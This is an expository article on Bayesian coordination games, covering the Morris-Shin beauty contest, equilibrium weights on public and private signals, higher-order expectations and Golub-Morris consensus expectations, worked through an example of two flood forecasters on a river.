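# Coordination Motives in Bayesian Games: How Agents with Private Information Balance Being Right Against Matching Their Neighbours

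## Private information and the wish to match others

A Bayesian game models several agents who choose actions while each lacks some information relevant to the outcome. In one family of these games, agents want their actions to fit an unknown fact about the world and to be close to the actions of certain others. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, calls the first wish the adaptation motive and the second the coordination motive. Many markets involve both motives. A firm sets its price based on costs and demand, but also on the prices of its suppliers and distributors. A securities dealer wants her quotes to track an asset's value while staying close to the quotes of the dealers she trades with. These games also matter to central banks, because an official announcement both informs people about the economy and gives them a common point to coordinate on. Morris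 and Shin, in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), built what became the standard version of the game to study that double role.

### Two forecasters and a river

Ines and Tom forecast floods in different towns on the same river. Tonight, at the same hour and without conferring, each must publish a figure for how high the river will crest tomorrow. Their employer marks them down for missing the true crest, and also for contradicting each other, because residents who hear two different figures tend to ignore both. Each has a gauge reading that the other cannot see, and both have the national weather service's bulletin. The bulletin gives 400 centimetres and Ines's gauge points to 440. If the gauges and the bulletin are equally reliable, her best estimate of the crest is the midpoint, 420.

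If only accuracy counted, she should publish 420. But she also has to guess Tom's figure. His gauge is right on average, so her best guess of his reading is 420, the same as her best guess of the crest. If Tom publishes his own best estimate, he will go halfway from the bulletin to his reading, so she expects about 410 from him. Because the two kinds of error count equally, her best figure is 415.

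Her figure moves towards the bulletin because that is the only evidence she knows Tom also has. If Tom reasons the same way, he will move his figure towards the bulletin too. She should then expect about 407.5 from him, which lowers her own best figure from 415 to 413.75. Repeating this reasoning produces rapidly shrinking corrections, and her figure settles near 413.3.

The best action differs from the best estimate in this way only when the forecasters have both private and shared evidence. Without gauges, both would estimate 400 and publish it. Without the bulletin or any other shared background, Ines would expect Tom's reading to equal her own on average and would publish 440. If both knew the crest for certain, they would both publish it. Morris and Shin note that under perfect information, matching the truth and matching each other require the same action.

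### The parts of the game

The unknown crest is the *state*, written θ. The figure that agent i publishes is her *action*, a_i. The employer's marking scheme is the *payoff*, and the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) write it for two agents, i and j, in a form equivalent to this:

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(a_i − a_j)²

The number r, between 0 and 1, is the *coordination weight*. It was one half on the river. Because the errors enter as squares, a miss twice as large costs four times as much, and the best reply turns out to be a simple weighted average. Setting the slope of the expected payoff to zero gives

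a_i = (1 − r) E_i[θ] + r E_i[a_j]

where E_i stands for the expectation of agent i given what she has seen. Ines's 415 is this formula with r = ½, an expected crest of 420 and an expected figure of 410 from Tom. In the version of Morris and Shin a very large population takes Tom's place, a_j becomes the average action, and the solution is a rule that puts a fixed weight on each piece of evidence. In network versions each agent cares about particular neighbours, to different degrees.

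The formula leads to an infinite regress, because what Ines expects from Tom depends on what she thinks he expects from her, and so on. In a group of ten, each player would need nine expectations about the others, then 81 expectations about their expectations, and more at each further level. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory, which until then had dealt almost entirely with players who fully know the rules of their game. His example was a price war between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its own.

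Harsanyi avoided the regress by supposing that a lottery held before play begins settles everything the players are uncertain about. Each player sees only her own part of the outcome, which Harsanyi called her *type*. All players know the lottery's odds, which he called the "basic probability distribution" and which are now usually called the *common prior*. The players then know the rules completely and are ignorant only of some earlier chance moves, as card players are of one another's hands, so the standard tools of game theory apply.

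In the river example, the lottery draws the crest, the error in the bulletin and the error in each gauge. Ines's type is the pair of numbers in front of her, 440 and 400. Her *strategy* is a rule that assigns a figure to every pair she might have seen, and 413.3 is the figure one such rule gives for tonight's pair. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of rules, one per player, in which each player's rule is the best available to her given her information and the others' rules.

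One can check a candidate rule by hand. Suppose Tom starts at the bulletin's figure of 400 and moves a third of the way towards his gauge reading. Ines expects his gauge to read 420, so she expects him to publish 406.7. Her best figure is halfway between that and her own estimate of 420, or 413.3, which is a third of the way from the bulletin's 400 to her gauge's 440. The same holds for any pair of readings, so if both use this rule, neither gains by changing it. The rule "publish your best estimate" fails this check because Ines's best reply to it was 415, not her estimate of 420.

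### Signals, precision and common knowledge

A *signal* is a noisy reading of the state θ. Agent i's *private signal*, x_i = θ + ε_i, is seen only by her, while everyone sees the *public signal*, y = θ + ε_y. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The *precision* of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, written τ_x for private signals and τ_y for the public one. For example, a gauge with a standard error of 20 centimetres has an error variance of 400 and a precision of 0.0025, and halving the standard error would quadruple the precision.

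To combine two normal signals, one looks for the value of θ that makes the pair of readings most likely. That value minimises τ_x(θ − x_i)² + τ_y(θ − y)², and a line of calculus gives

E_i[θ] = (τ_x x_i + τ_y y) / (τ_x + τ_y) = γx_i + (1 − γ)y

Here γ = τ_x / (τ_x + τ_y) is the *relative private precision*. The bell curve is symmetric, so the most likely value is also the expected one. When the precisions are equal, γ is one half and Ines's estimate is 420. If the gauge's error were 10 centimetres and the bulletin's 20, γ would be 0.8 and her estimate would be 432. Precisions add, so the combined estimate is always more precise than either signal alone.

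The calculation assumes that players know nothing about θ before they receive their signals. Morris and Shin model this with a uniform prior over the whole real line, a convenient idealisation. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* instead uses a normal prior shared by both agents, with no separate public signal. The algebra is almost the same, with the prior mean replacing y. The shared prior affects the players just as a public signal does, and the more precise it is, the less weight they give to their private signals.

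A signal is public here when it is common knowledge among the agents, which requires more than that everyone has seen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late, though each may think that only she knows. At that point the fact is *mutual knowledge*. It becomes *common knowledge* when a student announces it aloud, because each student then knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on through every level. David Lewis gave common knowledge its first full philosophical analysis in 1969, and Robert Aumann defined it independently in 1976.

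The distinction changes the number Ines publishes by almost seven centimetres. Suppose the weather service sends its figure of 400 to her and Tom in separate messages, and each believes that the other has only a gauge reading and that the other thinks the same of them. Ines still estimates the crest at 420. But she now expects Tom to publish his raw gauge reading, and her best guess for that is also 420, so she publishes 420. She would publish 413.3 only if she and Tom both knew that they shared the weather service's figure, even though the figure is equally reliable in both cases.

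The forecasters' choices are also what economists call *strategic complements*. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer used the term for firms in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. Firms' products are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one firm, such as a price cut, raises the marginal profit its competitors would get from playing more aggressively too. In the river game, for each centimetre Tom adds to his figure, Ines's marginal payoff from adding to hers rises by 2r. Anything that moves one forecaster's figure therefore tends to move the other's in the same direction.

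### The beauty contest and the guessing game

Economists call games of this kind *beauty contests*, after a passage in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936) in which Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice came nearest to the average preferences of all who entered. Competitors therefore had no reason to pick the faces they found prettiest, or even those that most people really found prettiest. Keynes wrote that they had reached the "third degree", that of "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and he believed that some went further. He granted that the stock market also contains serious-minded investors who buy on their best long-term estimate, and thought it mattered a great deal whether they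 or the investors trying to guess average opinion predominated. Morris and Shin give each agent both motives, so that, unlike the newspaper's readers, their agents are rewarded for being close to the truth as well as for matching others.

A different game is also called a beauty contest. In the guessing game that Nagel (1995) tested in the laboratory in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, players each name a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to p times the average, where p is a fraction announced beforehand. If p is ⅔, the target can never exceed 67, so a sensible player never chooses a higher number. If everyone realises this, nobody should go above 44, and repeating the argument leads to zero, the only equilibrium for any p below 1. Nagel pointed out that Keynes's contest corresponds to p = 1, where the argument no longer lowers the guesses and any number is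 an equilibrium if everyone picks it. Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental "Beauty Contest" Games*, named the guessing game a beauty contest after Keynes. By then, its inventor had been forgotten. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* identifies him as Alain Ledoux, who was among more than 6,000 chess players in an online run of the game.

A single payoff function covers both games. In *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) replaced the target a_j in the coordination term with λ times the average action of the other players. With λ = 1, this is the game of Morris and Shin. With r = 1 and λ below 1, it is close to the guessing game, except that every player earns something according to her distance from the target. The guessing game has no unknown state and no private information, so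 the only difficulty is judging how far ahead the other players think. Ines has to judge this too, but she also doesn't know the crest or what Tom's gauge shows.

### Aligned, correct and well-intentioned

*Action alignment* means that the agents' actions lie close together. Suppose the river crests at 450 centimetres and Tom's gauge reads 460. Under the equilibrium rule Ines publishes 413.3 and Tom 420, which are less than 7 centimetres apart but both at least 30 too low. If they had published their best estimates, 420 and 430, the figures would have been 10 apart but closer to the truth. On a night when the bulletin is right, the pull toward it improves both figures. Over many nights, though, the best estimates are more accurate, because they have the smallest average squared error of any estimates based on the same evidence. Morris and Shin warned of this danger in central banking, where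 a bank's statements can coordinate expectations away from the fundamentals.

Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, observe that if agents care only about matching one another, every possible action is an equilibrium when all of them take it. They could all choose 400, 900 or zero, so their agreement is not evidence about the truth. In the paper's model, giving accuracy any weight, however small, leaves a single equilibrium.

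In work on artificial intelligence, "alignment" usually refers to whether a system has the goals that people want it to have. Action alignment is separate and concerns whether agents' actions match. Two programs could publish identical flood forecasts in the service of a harmful aim, and two well-meaning programs could publish different ones. The payoffs in these games are given, and the theory describes what follows from them.

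### What the players have to know

The standard game assumes that everyone knows the payoffs, so Ines knows r and knows that Tom faces the same marking scheme. This assumption is mostly for convenience, since Harsanyi's lottery could also draw Tom's coordination weight and make it part of his type.

It also assumes that agents update by Bayes' rule from a common prior, which requires Ines to know how reliable the bulletin and both gauges are. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, separated "consistent" games, in which one prior can generate all the players' beliefs, from "inconsistent" games, in which no such prior exists. Real forecasters may well be playing an inconsistent game if they trained in different schools and read the same bulletin differently. Golub and Morris let agents start from different priors, and much of the theory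 still holds.

The strongest assumption is that each player expects the others to follow their equilibrium rules. Ines cannot learn from her gauge what rule Tom uses. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, identified conditions that would justify this expectation. For two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes she will do. For three or more, they also assumed a common prior and required the players' beliefs about one another's play to be common knowledge rather than just mutual knowledge.

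The damage done by a wrong expectation grows with the coordination weight, r. If Ines wrongly assumes that Tom publishes his best estimate, at r = ½ she chooses 415 instead of the equilibrium figure of 413.3, a difference too small to notice on the riverbank. At r = 0.9, the same mistake leads her to choose 411 instead of about 403.6.

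## The decision rule when everyone wants to match the average

In Morris and Shin's population game, no single agent can shift the average action. In equilibrium, every agent puts the same weight on the public signal, and that weight depends only on the coordination weight and the precisions of the public and private signals.

### A contest with no net winners

Agent i's payoff is

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

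where L_i is the average squared distance between her action and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over the population. The first term penalises her for missing the state. The second works like a contest, which she wins by being closer to the others than agents typically are. Since the values of L_i average out to L̄ by definition, the winners' gains always equal the losers' losses. Averaging payoffs over the population therefore removes the contest and leaves only the cost of missing the state.

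Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, rewrote the contest in a clearer form. If ā is the average action and σ² the variance of actions around it, L_i equals (a_i − ā)² + σ² and L̄ equals 2σ², so the second term becomes −r[(a_i − ā)² − σ²]. Suppose half the population publishes 410 and half publishes 430. Everyone is 10 away from the average of 420 and σ² is 100, so the term is zero for everyone. One agent who moves to 420 gains 100r. If everyone moves to 420, σ² falls to zero and nobody gains.

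No single agent can change L̄, so it does not affect her decision. Angeletos and Pavan also analysed the game without L̄, where everyone benefits from closeness, and found the same decision rule. Including L̄ matters only for judging whether the rule serves the group, because that depends on how much the group benefits from closeness. The contest also needs more than two players. Ines is as far from Tom as he is from her, so L_i − L̄ would always be zero for them, and their employer has to penalise contradictions directly.

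### Finding the rule by matching coefficients

Since agent i can change neither L̄ nor the spread σ², only her distance from the average matters in the contest. Her best reply is therefore Ines's, with the average action in place of Tom's:

a_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ] + rE_i[ā]

To use the decision rule, an agent needs an expectation of the average, which depends on everyone else's rule. Economists handle this by guessing the form of the rule and then finding the coefficients that make it an agent's best reply when everyone else uses it.

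Suppose everyone else follows a_j = by + (1 − b)x_j, with b still unknown. In a large population the private errors cancel out, so the average action is by + (1 − b)θ. Agent i knows y, and therefore expects an average of by + (1 − b)E_i[θ]. Putting this into her best reply and collecting terms gives

a_i = (1 − rb)E_i[θ] + rby

Her best estimate of the state is γx_i + (1 − γ)y, so she puts a weight of γ(1 − rb) on her private signal and the remainder on the public one. Her reply has the same form as the guess. For it to be the same rule, γ(1 − rb) must equal 1 − b, and solving for b gives

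b = (1 − γ)/(1 − rγ) = τ_y / (τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x)

When r = ½ and the bulletin and the gauge are equally precise, b is two-thirds. This gives the river rule, under which each agent chooses an action a third of the way from the bulletin's figure to their own gauge reading.

The equation for b does not depend on the size of the group. Murayama works with a finite number of agents, and the same equation holds if each of them spreads a total weight of r evenly over the others. This is because Ines expects every other forecaster's private error to be zero, however many there are.

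When others give the public signal a weight of b, Ines's best reply is to give it a weight of 1 − γ + rγb. Her corrections shrank quickly because each round of reasoning multiplies the remaining distance to equilibrium by rγ, which is one quarter on the river. If r and γ were both 0.9, the factor would be 0.81, and it would take eleven rounds to remove nine-tenths of the distance.

Matching coefficients finds the only equilibrium among rules of this linear form, but it can't rule out an equilibrium with a more complicated rule, such as one that gives the gauge more weight when the water is high. Morris and Shin argued that no such equilibrium exists by expanding the best reply into an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs. Angeletos and Pavan pointed out that this argument assumes the remainder of the series vanishes, which it does if actions have an upper and lower limit. For finite groups,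 *LQG Information Design* (Miyashita and Ui, 2023), which builds on earlier work by Ui, gives a condition on quadratic payoffs that guarantees a single equilibrium among all rules, linear or not. The game of matching the others' average meets this condition whenever r is between 0 and 1.

When agents have a shared prior and a public signal, Angeletos and Pavan combine them into one public estimate whose precision is the sum of theirs. Suppose both forecasters know from old records that crests average 380 centimetres, and the records are as precise a guide to tomorrow's crest as the bulletin. The public estimate becomes 390 with twice the bulletin's precision, and b rises to 0.8. Ines's best estimate of the crest is now 406.7, and she publishes 400.

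The coordination weight r can arise even when nobody wants to conform. Morris and Shin point out that the same equation appears in the "island economy" that Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas developed in the early 1970s to study money and prices. Producers on each island supply more when the local price exceeds their estimate of the average price elsewhere. Buyers demand less as the local price rises relative to their estimate of the money supply. The price at which supply equals demand is a weighted average of the expected money supply and the expected average price. The weight on the expected average price is r, which equals the slope of supply divided by the sum of the two slopes. If supply responds nine times as strongly as demand, r is 0.9.

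### Why the public signal gets extra weight

An agent who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of τ_y / (τ_y + τ_x). The equilibrium weight is the same except that τ_x is multiplied by 1 − r. Each agent therefore acts as if her private signal were less precise than it is, and more so as the coordination weight r rises. At r = 0.9, a private signal ten times as precise as the public one gets a weight of one half, compared with ten-elevenths in a best estimate of the state.

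This is because Ines has to predict both the crest and Tom's figure. The bulletin and her gauge are equally useful for predicting the crest, so each gets half the weight. The bulletin is much more useful than her gauge for predicting Tom's figure, because it enters his figure directly and is also evidence about what his gauge shows. If Tom gives the bulletin two-thirds of the weight, her best forecast of his figure gives it five-sixths. Her own figure is the average of the two forecasts, so it gives the bulletin two-thirds, the average of one half and five-sixths.

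Morris and Shin separate the extra weight from the ordinary use of evidence by writing the equilibrium action as

a_i = E_i[θ] + rγb(y − x_i)

The second term adjusts for coordination. For Ines it is one-sixth of the difference between 400 and 440, or −6.7 centimetres, which takes her from 420 to 413.3.

Morris and Shin say that agents "overreact" to public information, but stress that this requires no wishful thinking or irrationality. Ines still believes that 420 is the best estimate of the crest. Publishing 413.3 instead raises her expected squared miss of the crest by about 44 and lowers her expected squared distance from Tom by about 133. Each counts for half, so given how the employer marks her and what Tom is doing, her expected penalty is about 44 lower than if she published her honest estimate.

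As r approaches 1, so does b. *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (2019) describes the limiting case of a similar game, in which agents ignore their private signals and choose y. When agents don't care about accuracy at all, this is only one of many equilibria, but it is the one they approach as their concern for accuracy shrinks.

The rule also makes it hard to infer what a forecaster knows from her behaviour. If she gives the bulletin two-thirds of the weight, she may think the bulletin and her gauge equally precise and have a coordination weight of one half, or she may care only about accuracy and think the bulletin twice as precise. *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (Miyashita, 2024) studies this problem in general. An agent's actions may follow the state closely because her own signal is good, or because she is adjusting to other agents who are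 better informed.

### Shared error and individual error

Under the equilibrium rule, agent i misses the state by

a_i − θ = bε_y + (1 − b)ε_i

The first part of the error comes from the public signal, is the same for everyone, and has variance b²/τ_y. The second part comes from her own signal, differs from agent to agent, and has variance (1 − b)²/τ_x. Angeletos and Pavan call the first variance volatility and the second dispersion. A higher coordination weight always increases the shared error and reduces the individual error. With both precisions set to 1, the numbers are as follows.

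| Coordination weight r | Weight on public signal b | Individual error | Shared error | Total, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Agents' estimates differ only because of their individual errors, so agreement increases down the table, but total error does too. If the bulletin and the gauges each have a standard error of 20 centimetres, two forecasters who care only about accuracy typically publish figures 14 centimetres apart, and each typically misses the crest by 14. At r = 0.9, their figures are less than 3 centimetres apart, but each misses by about 18. They would do only a little worse if they ignored their gauges and copied the bulletin, which misses by 20. Residents who judged the forecasts by how well they agreed would trust them more even as their accuracy fell.

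The damage is greater for anyone who relies on the average of many forecasts, because averaging cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share. At r = 0, the average of a large group typically misses by 10 centimetres, compared with 14 for a single member. At r = 0.9, the average misses by about 18, and consulting more than one forecaster improves accuracy by almost nothing. The gauges contain as much information as before, but the published figures reflect hardly any of it.

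### When agents want to differ

In some settings an agent wants to do less of something when others do more of it. Economists call such actions *strategic substitutes*. Morris and Shin cover this case with the best reply a_i = E_i[θ] − ρE_i[ā], where ρ is positive and measures how strongly an agent moves away from the expected average. The guess now needs separate coefficients for the two signals, because they no longer add up to one. Matching them gives

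a_i = [1/(1 + ρ)] × [(1 + ρ)τ_x x_i + τ_y y] / [(1 + ρ)τ_x + τ_y]

The first factor reduces the size of the action, and agents would make the same reduction if they knew the state. The second factor is the earlier rule with −ρ in place of r. Because it multiplies the private signal's precision, τ_x, by 1 + ρ, agents now give that signal more weight than its precision warrants.

Miyashita's main example is a market of this kind. Many firms make the same product without knowing the demand level θ. The price is θ minus average output, and producing q units costs q²/2. A firm's best output is then the θ it expects minus the average output it expects, so ρ is 1. Suppose a trade report puts θ at 100 and a firm's own equally precise research puts it at 120. The firm's best estimate is 110. If it knew that θ was 110 and that its competitors knew this too, it would produce 55. In equilibrium it gives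 its own research two-thirds of the weight and produces about 56.7.

Good news in the trade report is worth less to the firm than good news in its own research, because every competitor reads the report, expands, and pushes the price down. Competitors expand less when the good news is in the firm's own research. Miyashita shows that the linear rule is the only equilibrium in this market, even when firms may use nonlinear rules.

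The excise tax in Miyashita's market changes how firms use information. If the government takes half the price, a firm with the same expectations does best to produce half as much, so it reacts half as strongly to the output it expects from others. When the trade report and the firm's private information are equally precise, the share of weight on the report rises from one third to two-fifths. A tax authority would mispredict firms' output if it assumed they used information as they did before the tax.

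Whether actions are complements or substitutes can depend on what the agents choose. Angeletos and Pavan compare two industries with many firms. In one, firms choose quantities, as in the Cournot model. Each wants to produce less when it expects the others to produce more, so firms give extra weight to private information. In the other, firms choose prices. Each wants to charge more when it expects the others to charge more, so firms give extra weight to public information.

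Actions can also be substitutes when agents have identical interests. Morris and Shin take an example from Roy Radner's 1962 work on teams, in which two members share a loss that includes the product of their errors. Errors in the same direction then add to the loss, while errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. An error in the public signal pushes both members the same way, so the best rules give that signal less weight than each member's own best estimate would.

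### What depends on quadratic losses and normal errors

With quadratic losses, an agent's choice depends only on her expectations, not on how uncertain she is. If the employer punished underestimates more heavily than overestimates, Ines would add a safety margin whose size depended on how unsure she was about the crest and about Tom. Angeletos and Pavan regard the quadratic form as an approximation to a wider class of payoffs. They call it crucial for keeping the analysis tractable, but conjecture that their results do not depend on it.

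Because the errors are normal, the best estimate is a weighted average with the same weights every night. If gauges occasionally jammed and gave wild readings, then the further Ines's reading lay from the bulletin, the more she should suspect a jam and the less weight she should give the reading, so no single value of b would describe her rule.

Much of the theory holds without normality. Miyashita and Ui's guarantee of a single equilibrium applies to any signal distribution, as long as payoffs are quadratic. They also show that each agent's average action is the same whatever information the agents receive. A weather service that changes what it publishes can therefore alter how widely the forecasts scatter and how closely they follow the river, but it cannot make rational forecasters publish figures that are too high on average. Morris and Shin found that agents still overreact to the public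 signal when each signal can take only two values. They conclude that neither normal errors nor the unbounded uniform prior is essential to the overreaction, although the exact formula for b requires a best estimate with fixed weights.

The formula also assumes that private errors are independent. If Ines's and Tom's gauges came from the same faulty batch, their errors would be correlated, so her reading would help her predict his more accurately and she would have less reason to rely on the bulletin. Morris and Shin analysed two players whose signal errors can be correlated in any pattern and found qualitatively similar effects. The pull towards the bulletin disappears only if both know that their gauges always show the same number. Each then knows everything the other knows, and both publish their best estimate.

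## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Ines's figure depends on what she expects Tom to publish, and his depends on what he expects her to publish. Matching coefficients avoids this regress by guessing the form of the rule they each end up using and solving for its coefficients. Following the regress step by step gives the same answer in the river example. The step-by-step method also works when signals are not normal or agents start from different priors, where there may be no simple rule to guess.

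### The action as a sum of expectations

Tom's best reply has the same form as Ines's. Substituting his into hers gives

a_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ] + (1 − r)r E_iE_j[θ] + r²E_iE_j[a_i]

The term E_iE_j[θ] is Ines's *second-order expectation*, meaning what she expects Tom to expect the crest to be. The last term contains her own action again, as she expects Tom to expect it, so the substitution can go on without end:

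a_i = (1 − r){E_i[θ] + rE_iE_j[θ] + r²E_iE_jE_i[θ] + …}

The weights 1 − r, (1 − r)r, (1 − r)r² and so on add up to one. Her action is therefore a weighted average of her expectations of every order, and a higher coordination weight r makes the higher-order expectations count for more. The average order under these weights is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9.

In the river example, Ines expects a crest of 420. She expects Tom to expect 410, and she expects him to expect her to expect 405. Each further order of expectation halves the remaining distance to the bulletin's 400. The equilibrium figure is 413.3, the average of these numbers with weights of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

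Morris and Shin proved the general pattern for their large population. An agent's expectation of order k is

γ^k x_i + (1 − γ^k)y

The proof is by induction on the order of expectation. Suppose the formula holds at order k − 1. Private errors cancel in a large population, so the average expectation of that order is γ^(k−1)θ + (1 − γ^(k−1))y. Agent i doesn't know θ and replaces it with her best estimate, γx_i + (1 − γ)y, so the weight on her private signal becomes γ^k. Even if her gauge is nine times as precise as the bulletin, so that γ is 0.9, its weight falls to about a third by the tenth order. Summing the private signal's weight over all orders, with order k weighted by (1 − r)r^(k−1), gives (1 − r)γ/(1 − rγ), which equals the 1 − b found by matching coefficients.

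### Why the orders differ

If one person makes all the estimates, the higher-order expectations equal the first-order one, since Ines's expectation of her own estimate is that estimate. The *law of iterated expectations* extends this to two people, as long as the one guessing the other's estimate knows nothing the other doesn't. For example, a resident who has read only the bulletin expects a crest of 400 and also expects Ines's estimate to be 400.

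But Ines has seen a gauge that Tom has not. She expects his estimate to be 10 centimetres below the crest, and she has no way to tell him.

The law of iterated expectations also fails for averages over many people. Suppose the crest will be 440 and a large population has gauges as precise as the bulletin. Their average estimate of the crest is 420, but their estimates of that average would themselves average 410. The law does not apply because the average expectation is not one person's expectation based on one body of evidence. Morris and Shin attribute agents' overreaction to public information to this failure. If the law held for averages, average expectations of every order would equal the first, and agents would choose their best estimates. They also cite Michael Woodford's argument that high-order beliefs are slow to change, which could explain why many macroeconomic series are persistent.

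### One surviving strategy or a continuum of conventions

After k substitutions, the remaining term in the regress is r^k times some expected action. Golub and Morris use this to show that rational players have little freedom when r is below 1.

Suppose the employer accepts only figures between 0 and 1,000 centimetres, and r is one half. Whatever Tom does, Ines's best reply is half her own estimate plus half of a figure between 0 and 1,000, so it lies between 210 and 710. Tom can reason the same way about his own reply. If Ines knows that he does, her best reply lies between 312.5 and 562.5, and another round narrows the range to about 363 to 488. The range halves each time and is less than a centimetre wide after ten rounds. In general, its width after k rounds is r^k times the original width. Mathematicians call a rule that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor a *contraction*.

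Game theorists call a strategy *rationalizable* if it survives every round of such reasoning. Here only one strategy per player survives, and together these form the equilibrium. The players therefore do not need to start out expecting one another to follow equilibrium rules, as long as their rationality, the payoffs and the way each forms beliefs are common knowledge. Golub and Morris prefer this foundation because their agents may have different priors, and it would be odd to assume that people who disagree about the world agree about how everyone will behave. But the reasoning takes more rounds as r rises. At r = 0.9, Ines would need 66 rounds to narrow her range to a centimetre.

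When r is exactly 1, the range never shrinks, and any fixed action that everyone chooses is an equilibrium. There are no other equilibria. To see why, take the highest action that any agent chooses after any signal. The agent who chooses it wants to match the average action she expects from her neighbours. None of them ever goes higher, so she must be certain that they all choose it too. The same reasoning applies to each of them, then to their neighbours, and so on until it covers every agent and every signal. Golub and Morris, following Shin and Williamson, call such a fixed common action a *convention*.

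The argument requires a chain between any two signals, in which an agent who receives one signal thinks it possible that another agent received the next. A public signal breaks the chain, because an agent who reads 400 in a bulletin doesn't think it possible that others read 500. The agents can then follow a separate convention for each bulletin.

As r approaches 1 from below, the single equilibrium approaches one particular convention out of the many.

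### Any network and any beliefs

Golub and Morris characterised that convention in a much more general setting than the river. The state can take finitely many values, and each agent receives one of finitely many signals. Each signal comes with beliefs about the state and about what the others have seen, and these beliefs need not come from a common prior. Agent i also divides her coordination weight among the others, giving agent j a share w_ij, so that the weight on matching j is g_ij = r w_ij. Let h_i(1) be her expectation of θ. Her expectations of higher orders follow from

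h_i(n + 1) = Σ_j w_ij E_i[h_j(n)]

and her action is

a_i = (1 − r){h_i(1) + r h_i(2) + r²h_i(3) + …}

If Ann wants to match only Bob, and Bob wants to match only Charlie, the third-order term is what Ann expects Bob to expect Charlie to expect.

The same formula gives the prices in a market where traders deal privately with one another. Suppose that in each period a security pays out with probability 1 − r, and otherwise its owner must sell it to a randomly chosen group of traders. Competing buyers bid what the security is worth to them, which is 1 − r times the payout they expect plus r times the price at which they expect to resell. When r is close to 1, the security is usually resold many times before it pays out.

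To find the limit, Golub and Morris represent the expectations as a random walk. A token starts on one agent's signal, say "Ann saw 1", and moves to another agent's signal, such as "Bob saw 0". The probability of this move is w_ij, the share of Ann's coordination motive that goes to Bob, times the probability that Ann, having seen 1, assigns to Bob having seen 0. Because each move depends only on the token's present position, the process is a *Markov chain*. Ann's expectation of order n is the estimate of θ at the signal where the token lands after n − 1 moves, averaged over the possible landing places.

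If the token can get from any signal to any other, then in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time on each, wherever it started. As r approaches 1, nearly all the weight in the formula for a_i falls on very high orders, where the starting point no longer matters. In the limit, all agents choose the same action, whatever signals they have seen. Golub and Morris call this action the *consensus expectation*. It is the average of the estimates attached to the signals, weighted by the token's share of time on each. Agents reach this consensus by reasoning at a single moment, without talking to or watching one another.

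### A worked example

Suppose Ines and Tom must each publish a probability that the river will flood. The state is 1 if it floods and 0 if it does not, and both assign a prior probability of 0.3 to a flood. Each has a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the sensors' errors are independent, and there is no bulletin.

If Ines's sensor shows 1, Bayes' rule gives her 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If it shows 0, she estimates about 0.05. After seeing a 1, she expects Tom's sensor to show 1 as well with probability 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1, or about 0.74. Tom estimates 0.79 if his sensor shows 1 and 0.05 if it shows 0, so her second-order expectation is 0.74 × 0.79 + 0.26 × 0.05, or about 0.60. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

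| Order of expectation | After a signal of 1 | After a signal of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each step multiplies the distance from the prior, 0.3, by about 0.6, so both columns converge to 0.3. At r = ½, Ines publishes 0.65 after a 1 and 0.12 after a 0. At r = 0.9 she publishes 0.41 and 0.24, and at r = 0.99 she publishes 0.31 and 0.29. By then her sensor has almost no effect on what she publishes, although it is just as reliable and she still privately believes that a flood is likely after a 1 and very unlikely after a 0.

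The limit is 0.3 because the token spends 34 per cent of its time on signals of 1 and 66 per cent on signals of 0, which are the probabilities of those signals under the prior. Averaging the posteriors, 0.79 and 0.05, with these weights gives the prior.

### When the prior decides

More generally, Golub and Morris show that the consensus expectation equals the prior expectation of the state in any network and for any finite set of signals, provided that the agents have a common prior and their signals are linked. Better sensors do not change the limit unless they are perfect, in which case both forecasters publish the truth. At 99.99 per cent accuracy the limit is still 0.3, although r must be far closer to 1 than with less accurate sensors before the forecasts come near it.

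The network starts to matter when agents disagree beforehand. Suppose neither forecaster has a sensor, and each knows that Ines puts the probability of a flood at 0.2 and Tom puts it at 0.6. Ines's expectations of successive orders are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and so on. They never settle, but their discounted sum does, and as r approaches 1 both forecasters publish 0.4. In a larger group, the weight on each agent's prior expectation is the share of time the token spends on that agent. This is her *eigenvector centrality*, which is high if others want to match her, especially if those others are themselves central. (When r is well below 1, Katz-Bonacich centrality, which discounts long chains, plays a similar role.)

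The equal split between Ines and Tom also depends on their having the same coordination weight. If Tom cared only about matching and Ines cared even slightly about accuracy, both would publish 0.2. Tom would copy whatever he expected from her, so only her opinion would have any influence.

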